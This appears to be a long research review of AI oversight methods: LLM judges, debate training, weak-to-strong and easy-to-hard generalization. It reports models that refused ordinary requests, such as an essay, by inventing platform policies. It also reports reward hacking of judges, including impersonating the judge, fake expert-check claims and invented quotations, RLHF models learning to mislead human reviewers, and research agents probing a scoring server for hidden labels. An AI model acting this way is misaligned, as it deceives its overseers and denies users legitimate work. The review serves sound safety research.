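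Giving the judge source material is a more promising substitute, at least for checking facts. Kumar and colleagues describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that its sources did not give a price. A judge shown only this cautious reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, but when shown the sources, it pointed to the price range in them. On a larger set of claims, three judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source material and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it (0.5 is chance). Paying at least ten times as much for a judge did not make up for the missing sources.

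The source material for a research plan might include the cited papers and earlier data. A judge could use these to check the plan's claims about past results, but they would not be enough to determine whether its research question is worth studying.

Feedback from a judge that lacks the relevant material can make work worse. In an experiment on following instructions, a model initially met 84% of the requirements. After it revised its work using comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions, it met only 70%. When simply told to revise, it met 87%. Comments from a judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements lowered the model's score nearly as much as comments from the judge that saw neither.

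Developers could try to correct a judge's errors using a small set of trustworthy labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of trustworthy labels needed by more than half. A team that would need 600 expert labels without a judge would still need at least 300 with such a judge.

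## Training models to win a judge's approval

A small set of trustworthy labels can show how often a judge errs on a model's current answers. But training the model to win the judge's approval changes those answers, so a judge that did well on the earlier ones can become unreliable.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. But it accepts 95% of answers, right or wrong, that begin by claiming an expert has checked them. If only one answer in a thousand begins this way, the flaw hardly affects the judge's measured accuracy. A model that solves 60% of problems and never makes the claim earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If it adds the claim to every answer, it earns 0.95. Right and wrong answers then earn the same average reward, so the model no longer learns to solve problems from it.

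*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's errors include noise, which is random, and bias, which is systematic. Training can keep increasing whatever the bias favors, such as length or flattery. Testing the judge on ordinary answers measures only the bias that those answers trigger. The more accurate judge can even be the one that models exploit more often during training, as Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found with two judges in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*.

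### Decline under one-sided training

This decline is easy to measure in mathematics. In the Google DeepMind experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, the policy (the model in training) was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy was slightly less accurate than the judge at first but soon overtook it. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. The researchers trained on half of them and tested on the other half.

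In the one-sided runs, which had no critic, accuracy on the test problems rose to a peak of 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less and less informative about which answers were right.

The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% point. It also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

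Tricks like these may be easier to learn than mathematics. A model trained on the true answers earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, but this gap was much smaller for models trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the same trick fools the judge on many problems, while each mathematical skill applies to fewer.

Two simple remedies failed. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. When the model had to write short, numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell further.

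### Adding a trained critic

With a critic competing for the judge's votes, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. To two decimal places, the reported 45% of the gap comes from

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

This figure is imprecise, partly because only one run used the true answers. If that run's peak were at the lower end of its 95% interval, 75.9%, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. If debate's peak were at the lower end of its interval, 73.7%, the figure would be 23%. The intervals are probably too narrow, because several attempts at the same problem are counted as independent.

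The 45% figure also comes from comparing each kind of run at its most accurate point, which the researchers could find only by using the answer key. Under debate, accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak for much of the rest. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key would not know to stop a one-sided run at 72.6%.

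Slower training may explain part of the stability. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the one-sided runs, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, so the solver had trained less at any given step. Given the long plateau, slower training is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but a longer run could still end in decline.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that accuracy then collapsed. Caps of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but the critic still used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded.

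A 150-word limit on critiques could do more harm on research tasks than on mathematics. A critic can point out a wrong sum in a few words, but may need more than 150 to explain why an experiment does not support its conclusion. A longer limit, however, would give the critic more room to mislead the judge.

The judge may limit what a critic can contribute. In a separate test, the researchers kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, using true labels. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when that was its only task, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

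The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Debate then helped more if the solver could reply to the critic. With this extra turn, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate under the standard judge. The solutions improved even though the critic had learned to invent quotations from the solution and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations.

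### Why studies of critics disagree

In another 2026 mathematics experiment, Wells and colleagues also found that debate training made solutions more accurate. But Kenton and colleagues write that, in this experiment, the critic learned to make spurious attacks and the judge became less reliable as training went on.

Solutions can improve even as the judge becomes less accurate, because training depends on how much higher right answers score than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic lowers these rates to 40% and 10%. On a mixture of 60 right and 40 wrong answers, the judge's accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, but the solver can still learn from its verdicts because the gap between the two rates is still 30 points. A trick that lets the solver's wrong answers score as high as its right ones does more damage, because it removes that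 gap.

Another difference is that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training, while the DeepMind model still had to learn to solve many of its problems. Wells and colleagues therefore limited their model's reasoning to 768 tokens, and training may have raised accuracy partly by teaching it to use those tokens better.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested critics without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model scored the results as the judge. The researchers then imitated training by drawing several solutions and keeping the one the judge scored highest, a method called best-of-N. They could optimize the critic the same way, by keeping the critique that lowered a solution's score the most.

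The main test used 28 questions: programming problems, ARC puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on ARC puzzles. Adding a critic generally helped, but choosing the most damaging of ten critiques was not detectably better than using ordinary ones. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming and ARC, but on Lean they lowered it and made the judge more likely to accept the proofs. Letting the solver think for longer worked better on Lean than debate did.

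Even an effective critique could be wrong. In one problem, a program had to calculate how many steps a random walker takes, on average, to visit every point on a tree. For a tree made up of only the starting point and its two neighbors, the program's formula gave 6. A critique gave the correct figure as 4, and the judge gave the program no chance of being right. The correct figure is 5. The first step reaches one neighbor. From there, each attempt to reach the other neighbor takes two steps and has an even chance of succeeding, which adds four steps on average. Arcadia Alignment presents the critique as a successful counterexample. The program was wrong, but the judge had accepted a faulty argument.

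The Arcadia results suggest that an ordinary critic is enough, while Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic had to train alongside the solver. In their preliminary runs, fixed critics worked no better than no critic. One likely reason for the difference is that best-of-N selects solutions separately for each question, so the solver cannot learn a trick on one question and use it on the next. The DeepMind solver, by contrast, learned to impersonate the judge in nearly every solution. A fixed critic might handle the answers a model already writes but fail against a model that has adapted over many training steps. Arcadia's sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from optimizing the critic.

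A model arguing the other side may help a judge even if it doesn't rebut its opponent. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. Training the model to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no clear improvement. Judges were right 77% of the time in debates where each side could answer the other, and almost as often (75%) when they read two one-sided cases written independently.

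As training went on, the debaters quoted 96% more text from the stories. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker beside a well-supported one, so competition discourages empty assertions. This effect depends on the judge being able to recognize genuine evidence, which the software in this experiment guaranteed by marking real quotations. On a question about values, both sides could quote accurately and the judge might still have no good way to compare their cases.

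### Training on tasks without an answer key

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold-standard judge for general chat requests. They trained smaller judges on its scores, trained models against those judges, and then used gpt-oss-120b to grade the resulting models. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before giving a score, and others gave one immediately.

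As in mathematics, models trained against the judges that did not reason eventually scored worse with the gold-standard judge, even as their scores from the training judge rose to the maximum. Larger judges only delayed the decline. Models trained against reasoning judges seemed to do much better. Their gold-standard scores improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped.

The researchers found the explanation by reading the outputs. One model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When a user asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy prohibited writing essays. It then added a marker suggesting that the response had ended, invented a policy banning exactly this request, and praised its own refusal. The gold-standard judge gave the response the highest possible score. The researchers found the same strategy throughout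 the more than 100 outputs they inspected, and the gold-standard judge still failed to detect it after they rewrote its instructions to warn against it.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a separate benchmark. On creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the small model's outputs to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed the small model above Gemini 2.5.

Tests on ordinary answers did not predict these results. One judge that used written criteria but did not reason agreed with the gold-standard judge at 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, yet models trained against it soon lost the gold-standard judge's approval. The reasoning judge behind the refusals had a lower agreement of 0.86. It looked better for training based on the gold-standard scores, but those scores did not show that it had produced better answers.

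Liu and colleagues' results also show how a stronger judge kept out of training, the check Kenton and colleagues suggest for fuzzy tasks, can fail. Their reasoning judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, so they may have picked up its blind spots. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without those explanations, models no longer earned high scores from the gold-standard judge. A less closely related judge would probably be a safer check, but GPT-4.1 had no such role in training and still misjudged the refusals.

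An adversary does not necessarily help on open-ended work either. In *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, Kim (2026) trained a model to write legal arguments that would survive an attack by an earlier copy of itself. Kim also trained a comparison model without the adversary or the reward for survival. An independent judge model, which was not told which model wrote each argument, preferred the first model's arguments 28 times and the second's 29 times, with nine ties. A small follow-up with a stronger adversary ended 32 to 32, with two ties.

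These samples are too small to rule out a useful effect. Winning 28 of the 57 comparisons that produced a winner is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 62%. Small samples can also suggest an effect that isn't there. In an earlier test, an apparent 29% advantage on 18 cases vanished after Kim expanded the sample to 29 cases.

Kim examined what the adversary cited and found a more basic flaw in the reward. The reward measured how well the model's citations matched a list of relevant legal authorities, and was meant to fall when the adversary's citations undermined the argument. But a capable opposing lawyer cites different law, which was not on the list, so the adversary's attacks barely changed the reward. The two models may therefore have trained for nearly the same goal. If so, a stronger adversary would have made little difference, and the null result is weak evidence against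 competition itself.

### People as the judges

Models can learn to mislead people in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with automatic rewards designed to imitate human approval. They then asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. People had three minutes for questions about long passages, which they could consult, and ten minutes for programming problems, for which they could run their own tests.

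| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about passages, reward based on judgments of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Questions about passages, reward based on general chat preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often, so the problem came from using a reward that imitated human approval.

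The reviewers spent slightly longer on programs the models wrote after training and created slightly more tests for them, so they were not simply paying less attention. But those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a reviewer wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full test suite. On the reading questions, the models became better at inventing evidence and at giving consistent arguments for wrong answers.

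Developers often discover a bad reward by reading a few outputs, as Liu and colleagues did. The invented policies were easy to recognize. Wen and colleagues point out that this check can fail when training has made the outputs more convincing to people, including the developers. They also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did hardly better than guessing on the models in Wen and colleagues' study.

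### A peak that nobody can see

Without an answer key, a developer may have only the judge's score, which can keep rising long after the answers have stopped improving.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this on medical questions. A rubric for each question listed what a good answer should contain, and GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria a response met. On answers written before training, it agreed with the majority of a panel of three stronger models on 83% of criteria. At each check during training, the panel reviewed the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited since the previous check. It unanimously rejected 39% of them at the first check and 65% at the end.

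On HealthBench, the test built on physicians' criteria, the model did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The score GPT-4o-mini gave the model peaked at or just before the end of training, so a developer who relied on it would have trained for about 250 steps too long. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) likewise found that judge hacking appeared late in training. Grading the model every 20 steps with a stronger judge from a different model family revealed declines that scores at the end of the run missed.

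A stronger training judge, gpt-oss-120b, largely solved the problem that the panel could measure. The panel's scores rose with the reward, and HealthBench scores improved until the end of training. But when strong models compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's. Training had made answers more complete, but the strong models found them less factually correct, less concise and less relevant. These models could have biases of their own, such as a preference for shorter answers, and there was no answer key to settle the disagreement.

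Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric. In all four main runs, on medicine and science, the signal reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. However, it measures only how well the model has learned the rubric. With the stronger training judge, it kept improving until the last check, even though the judges that did not use the rubric preferred the untrained model.

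## Weak-to-strong training on language, chess, chat, mathematics and code

A model that trains against a judge for hundreds of steps has many chances to find the judge's mistakes. In weak-to-strong training, the weak model's labels are fixed in advance, so the strong model (the student) cannot search for the weak model's mistakes by trial and error, but it can still learn the mistakes in the labels.

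Burns and colleagues ran the first large test in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had used about ten million times as much computing in pretraining as the smallest. They tested three kinds of task: yes-or-no questions from 22 language datasets, chess puzzles with one best move, and pairs of chat replies, for which the model had to predict which reply a human rater had preferred. OpenAI had used these pairs to train reward models for ChatGPT, so the chat task was the closest to real use. It was also where students recovered the least of the performance gap:

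| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised recovery to nearly 80% in the hardest case |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest teachers, over 40% with some teachers close to the student's size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Chat preferences | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the chat text, which added 10 to 20 points |

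The chess results show that recovery can be poor even on tasks with an answer key. A method that works on one task also may not work on another. Passing labels up through intermediate models helped only a little on language and not at all on chat. For chat, the researchers instead trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which replies the raters preferred. Recovery reached 30% to 40% when they also stopped training at the best moment, but they needed the correct labels to find that moment.

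Burns and colleagues did not know why students did so much worse on chat. A good reply may be a harder concept to elicit from a model than a true statement. The gap may also look wider than it is if the ceiling model learned the raters' habits.

Questions about values can be easy to supervise. Four of the 22 language datasets cover ethics, with questions such as whether an excuse is valid. When the research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with openly available models, a teacher with half a billion parameters did almost perfectly on three of the ethics datasets, leaving no gap for a student to close. Every question in these datasets has an agreed answer, unlike contested moral questions.

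### Training a student to trust itself

In plain training, the student moves its prediction toward the teacher's label. The confidence loss instead moves it toward a mixture of the label and the student's own current answer:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer

Suppose the teacher's label gives a 0.7 probability that an answer is right, while the student gives 0.2. Plain training would use 0.7 as the target, pushing the student to reverse its prediction. This method instead rounds the student's prediction to 0 and averages it with the teacher's label, using a weight α for the rounded prediction. With α = 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, close to the student's original 0.2. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, so that the student can first learn the task from its teacher.

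With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median recovery on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt smaller students. EleutherAI, whose student had 8 billion parameters, found that it helped on 16 of 21 datasets, though the average gain was small enough to be due to chance.

The rounding step limits where developers can use the method. Burns and colleagues set the cutoff so that half of each batch counted as right, because they had balanced their datasets that way. They consider rounding practical only when there are few possible answers, which rules out essays and research plans.

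The confidence loss also assumes that the student is usually right when it disagrees with its teacher. If the student is confidently wrong, training reinforces the mistake. EleutherAI similarly warns that a student repeatedly relabeling its own training data might eventually settle on whatever rule comes most naturally to it, even one unrelated to the task. Two rounds of relabeling brought no consistent improvement.

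### Copying the teacher's mistakes

After plain training, students often agreed with their teachers at a higher rate than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer, even though they had more capacity to imitate. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language datasets, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised recovery by 15 percentage points over training to the end.

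Burns and colleagues also compared equally accurate sets of labels with different mistakes, and confirmed that random errors do less damage than systematic ones. In the most extreme test, they added a sentence to every question stating whether the teacher had labeled the answer as correct, so the student could imitate the teacher just by reading that sentence. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

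This test relates to the first of two ways the researchers say their setup differs from reality. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from human writing. Today's large models have had no similar training in predicting small models' mistakes. The experiments may therefore understate how much of a problem copying will be when people are the teachers.

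The other difference is that the students were probably pretrained on human discussions of similar tasks. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might never have appeared in any text, which could make it harder to elicit. To test this, Burns and colleagues used image models pretrained on pictures without category labels. The teacher was 56.6% accurate, the student reached 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%, for a PGR of 7.6 / 18.3 = 0.42. Weak labels can therefore elicit knowledge that people never expressed in a model's pretraining data, at least when each picture has a clear category.

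### Weak supervision of written answers

In most of these experiments the student classified something, but developers usually want models to write answers. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) had small models write database queries, replies to instructions and solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Larger models trained on these outputs outperformed the small models on all three tasks, but did much worse than when they were trained on correct examples.

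The researchers then added a second stage, common in chatbot training, in which the weak supervisor chooses between pairs of the student's answers. This stage brought little or no improvement, even on mathematics and code. It did improve the mathematics results when the choices were perfectly accurate. Weak preference labels can therefore fail even on a subject with checkable answers, so the poor chat results in 2023 may be partly due to the kind of label, not only the subject.

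Ye and colleagues got better results by using the same choices to revise the training data than by training on the preferences directly. When the supervisor preferred the student's answer to the original example, they put the student's answer into the training data, then trained a new student on the revised data. Revising the data also worked better when people working under time limits supplied the examples and choices for the instruction task.

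On tasks with known answers, developers can also learn which of the teacher's labels to discard. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used mathematics problems with known answers to train a small network to predict, from a teacher's internal activity, whether the teacher's answer was correct. They then applied the network to the teacher's solutions to harder problems and trained students on the solutions it rated most likely to be correct.

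In one case, the teacher solved only 4.3% of competition problems. The student solved 18.9% before training, 26.6% after training on the filtered solutions and 27.4% after training on correct ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's score, and report that the filtered solutions recovered 91% of the gain from correct ones. Burns and colleagues' formula measures from the teacher's score instead, which would give a recovery of 97%, but would also give the student 63% before any training. Randomly chosen solutions worked nearly as well as filtered ones, bringing the student to 26.0%.

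The filter worked on new datasets in the same format but became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. So before using it on a new judgment-heavy task, a developer would probably need trustworthy labels for a similar one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test it on preferences.

### Agents that search for better methods

In an Anthropic project published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong training methods. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The three tasks were choosing the better of two chat replies, deciding whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and deciding whether a program was correct.

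The researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and achieved a best PGR of 0.23 on chat. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting idea, such as reweighting the training data. The agents shared findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a server, which compared them with hidden labels and returned a PGR. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

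The researchers then applied the agents' two best chat methods to mathematics and code. They could adjust settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code for the best method, the latter still twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate on code.

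Chat had the lowest PGR in 2023 and now had the highest. The agents had developed their methods on chat, so this does not show that preferences had become easier to supervise than code. They could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test data, and the 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method would do on new chat data.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a later project in which agents worked on problems such as deception.

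### Estimating the teacher's error rates

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78 on chat, estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels. It first prompts the untrained student to choose the better reply, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. It then averages the answers to get a starting probability that each reply is the better one.

The method then estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of comparison. The estimate depends on how confident the teacher was, how strongly the student preferred one reply, whether that preference changed with the wording, and whether the two models agreed. The method chooses the error rates that best fit the teacher's labels, without using any ground-truth labels.

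Bayes' rule combines the two sources. Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. On comparisons like this one, the method estimates that the teacher chooses B 80% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The probability that B is better is then

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 = 46%

The teacher's choice raises the probability from 30% to 46%, which is not enough to change the student's view. If the teacher chose B equally often whichever reply was better, its choice would carry no information and the probability would stay at 30%.

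Finally, the student trains on these corrected probabilities. The method then uses the student's new predictions to re-estimate the teacher's error rates and correct the labels again. The agents' version repeated this cycle twice.

Without correct labels, the method has to rely on the student's initial predictions to identify the teacher's mistakes. If the student systematically prefers longer replies, a teacher that correctly chooses a shorter one may look unreliable. If both models make the same mistake, the method would treat the wrong label as reliable.

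### The test on production data

Wen and colleagues tried this method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The researchers attribute the result to the student model's preferences between the replies, which were too weak before training to correct many labels. They had asked the model to answer immediately with A or B, and they think letting it reason first might have worked better. Since they tried only one method and one way of asking, the result is only weak evidence that the approach cannot work at this scale.

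The production test also provides little evidence about the agents' best method. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' "most effective", but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that estimates error rates. They report no production test of the method that reached 0.97.

### Why the agents searched on chat

Wen and colleagues ran their search on chat instead of mathematics or code, the usual test beds for oversight, because the agents found ways to solve those two tasks without the teacher.

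On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could mark solutions against that answer and ignore the teacher's labels. On code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs. They also grouped programs by which model had probably written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct programs.

These shortcuts produced accurate labels, so they might be useful to a developer who only wanted to check mathematics or code. But they don't show whether a weak supervisor can teach a strong model, and a developer could not use them to judge a research plan. Code is easy to score because anyone can run a program to see whether it works, but this also makes it easy to bypass the supervision that the experiment is meant to test.

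The shortcuts also worked on harder problems, so testing on those problems did not expose them. The best method's scores on mathematics and code are therefore more informative than scores from a search on those tasks would have been, because the agents developed the method on tasks where these shortcuts were not available.

Chat was still open to other tricks. On any yes-or-no task, an agent could change one prediction, resubmit the full set and see whether the PGR rose. If it did, the new prediction was correct. Agents used this to get labels for the five examples they were least sure about. They also trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Anthropic says the researchers disqualified the hacks they detected and had not predicted any of them.

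### A fixed set of human ratings

On chat, a fixed set of human ratings defined the correct label. The ratings for training and for the main test came from two datasets by the chipmaker NVIDIA, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people compare each pair of replies on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They averaged the three ratings that agreed most. If those three were more than two points apart, they discarded the pair, partly because the task might be "overly subjective".

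Suppose five people compare two replies and give ratings of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, where a positive rating favors the second reply. The researchers would keep the first three ratings and label the second reply as better, although two of the five people preferred the first. A student that agrees with this label has matched the majority. The dataset also leaves out many of the comparisons on which people disagree most, which are the ones that most resemble contested questions of value.

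Different preference datasets can also reward different things. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students on one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on others about the same quality. With plain weak-to-strong training, students averaged 1.0 percentage point below the ceiling on their training dataset and 6.4 points below it on the others. The reported figures imply that 5.2 of those 6.4 points would have remained even if the students had trained on the original human labels, so most of the shortfall came from differences between the datasets. The datasets differ in their questions, writing styles and instructions to raters, and Le and colleagues could not tell which differences mattered most.

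The confidence loss also had mixed results on preference data. In one test, a student trained with it on HelpSteer3 was 2.1 points less accurate than its teacher on that dataset but 8.1 points more accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A student trained without it was more accurate than its teacher on both, by 1.7 points on HelpSteer3 and 1.5 points on Anthropic's data. A developer who tested only on HelpSteer3 would therefore have chosen plain training, even though the confidence loss transferred better to Anthropic's data.

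PGR can become almost meaningless on such data. In one case, the confidence loss produced a PGR of 1,537% from a gain of 1.23 percentage points over the teacher. The reported figures imply that a student trained on the human labels would have beaten the teacher by only 0.08 points.

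## Easy-to-hard generalization and training without labels

Weak-to-strong training has to work despite mistaken labels. Easy-to-hard generalization tries to avoid them by training only on cases that people can label reliably. Unsupervised elicitation uses no outside labels. It searches for a set of answers that are consistent with one another according to a pretrained model.

### Easy examples, hard questions

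Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, eight or ten answered questions as examples and then tested it on hard questions. The examples were either easy or hard, judged by measures such as school grade. The researchers reported how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

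All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. If the model scores 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, easy examples recover 80% of the gap. The floor is the same model's accuracy without examples, whereas in weak-to-strong training it is a weaker model's accuracy.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Gap recovered (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
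| School science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| Science and mathematics | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| General knowledge | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Only the school science estimate is precise. The mathematics figure may also be high largely because the model scored so low without examples. Across all the mathematics problems, easy and hard, it solved 4.8% without examples and 56% with eight, so the examples may mostly have shown it how to set out its reasoning. Hase and colleagues tested whether showing the answer format was enough and found that it was not, but they tested this only on the college and general-knowledge questions.

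Recovery fell as the gap in difficulty grew. On college questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Easy data could still work better when hard labels were unreliable. On the college questions, training on easy data with 10% of the labels wrong worked better than training on hard data with 20% wrong.

Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples prompt a model to use what it already knows about giving correct answers, however hard the question is. They could test this only on hard questions that people had already labeled reliably, and they caution that the result may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems.

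### Scorers trained on easy mathematics

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) expected the skill of checking solutions to carry over to harder problems better than the skill of writing them. They used competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, and trained a solver and a scorer on levels 1–3. The scorer then rated solutions to problems at every level.

In one test, the solver wrote many solutions to each problem, a scorer rated them, and the researchers chose the answer whose solutions had the highest total score. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter solver got 52.5% of the test problems right this way. Majority voting with 256 solutions per problem got 46.0% right. The scorer's advantage over majority voting was larger on the hard problems.

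Sun and colleagues also used the scorer as a reward for training a 7-billion-parameter solver. It reached 34.0%, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all five levels. But nearly all of the improvement came on easy problems:

| | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| After | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The gain on hard problems is about three more correct answers out of roughly 260. When the researchers used a different training algorithm with the same kind of scorer, accuracy on hard problems fell to 10.7%. They also chose the best version of each model using validation problems from all five levels, so they relied on answers to hard problems that a real developer would not have. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using a scorer trained on easy problems to pick among solutions than for using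 it as a training reward.

The scorer also helped on programming problems. With training only on introductory problems, using it to choose the best of 16 programs raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7%, and the number of competition problems solved from 0 to 3 out of 100.

### When the gap in difficulty grows

Later studies found less transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked questions by how well thousands of language models had answered them. They divided each of six test sets into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighboring levels, and at more distant levels it sometimes made models worse than before training.

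Kordi and colleagues' results conflict with those of Hase and colleagues partly because the two studies define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that the questions that are hard for models are mostly not the ones that are hard for people. Questions that are easy for people therefore include many that are hard for models, which may make them better training data than questions that are easy for models. The relevant question for oversight is which cases people can label. Kordi and colleagues also trained models that could already follow instructions, so training may have had less ability left to draw out.

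Results from reinforcement learning are mixed as well. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports that small models trained on mathematics problems from difficulty levels 1–3 did about as well as models trained on all five levels. This may only mean that small models learn little from problems they almost never solve. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained on harder problems did better overall, while those trained on easier ones "fail to generalize upward".

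### Finding labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own training data. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other:

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

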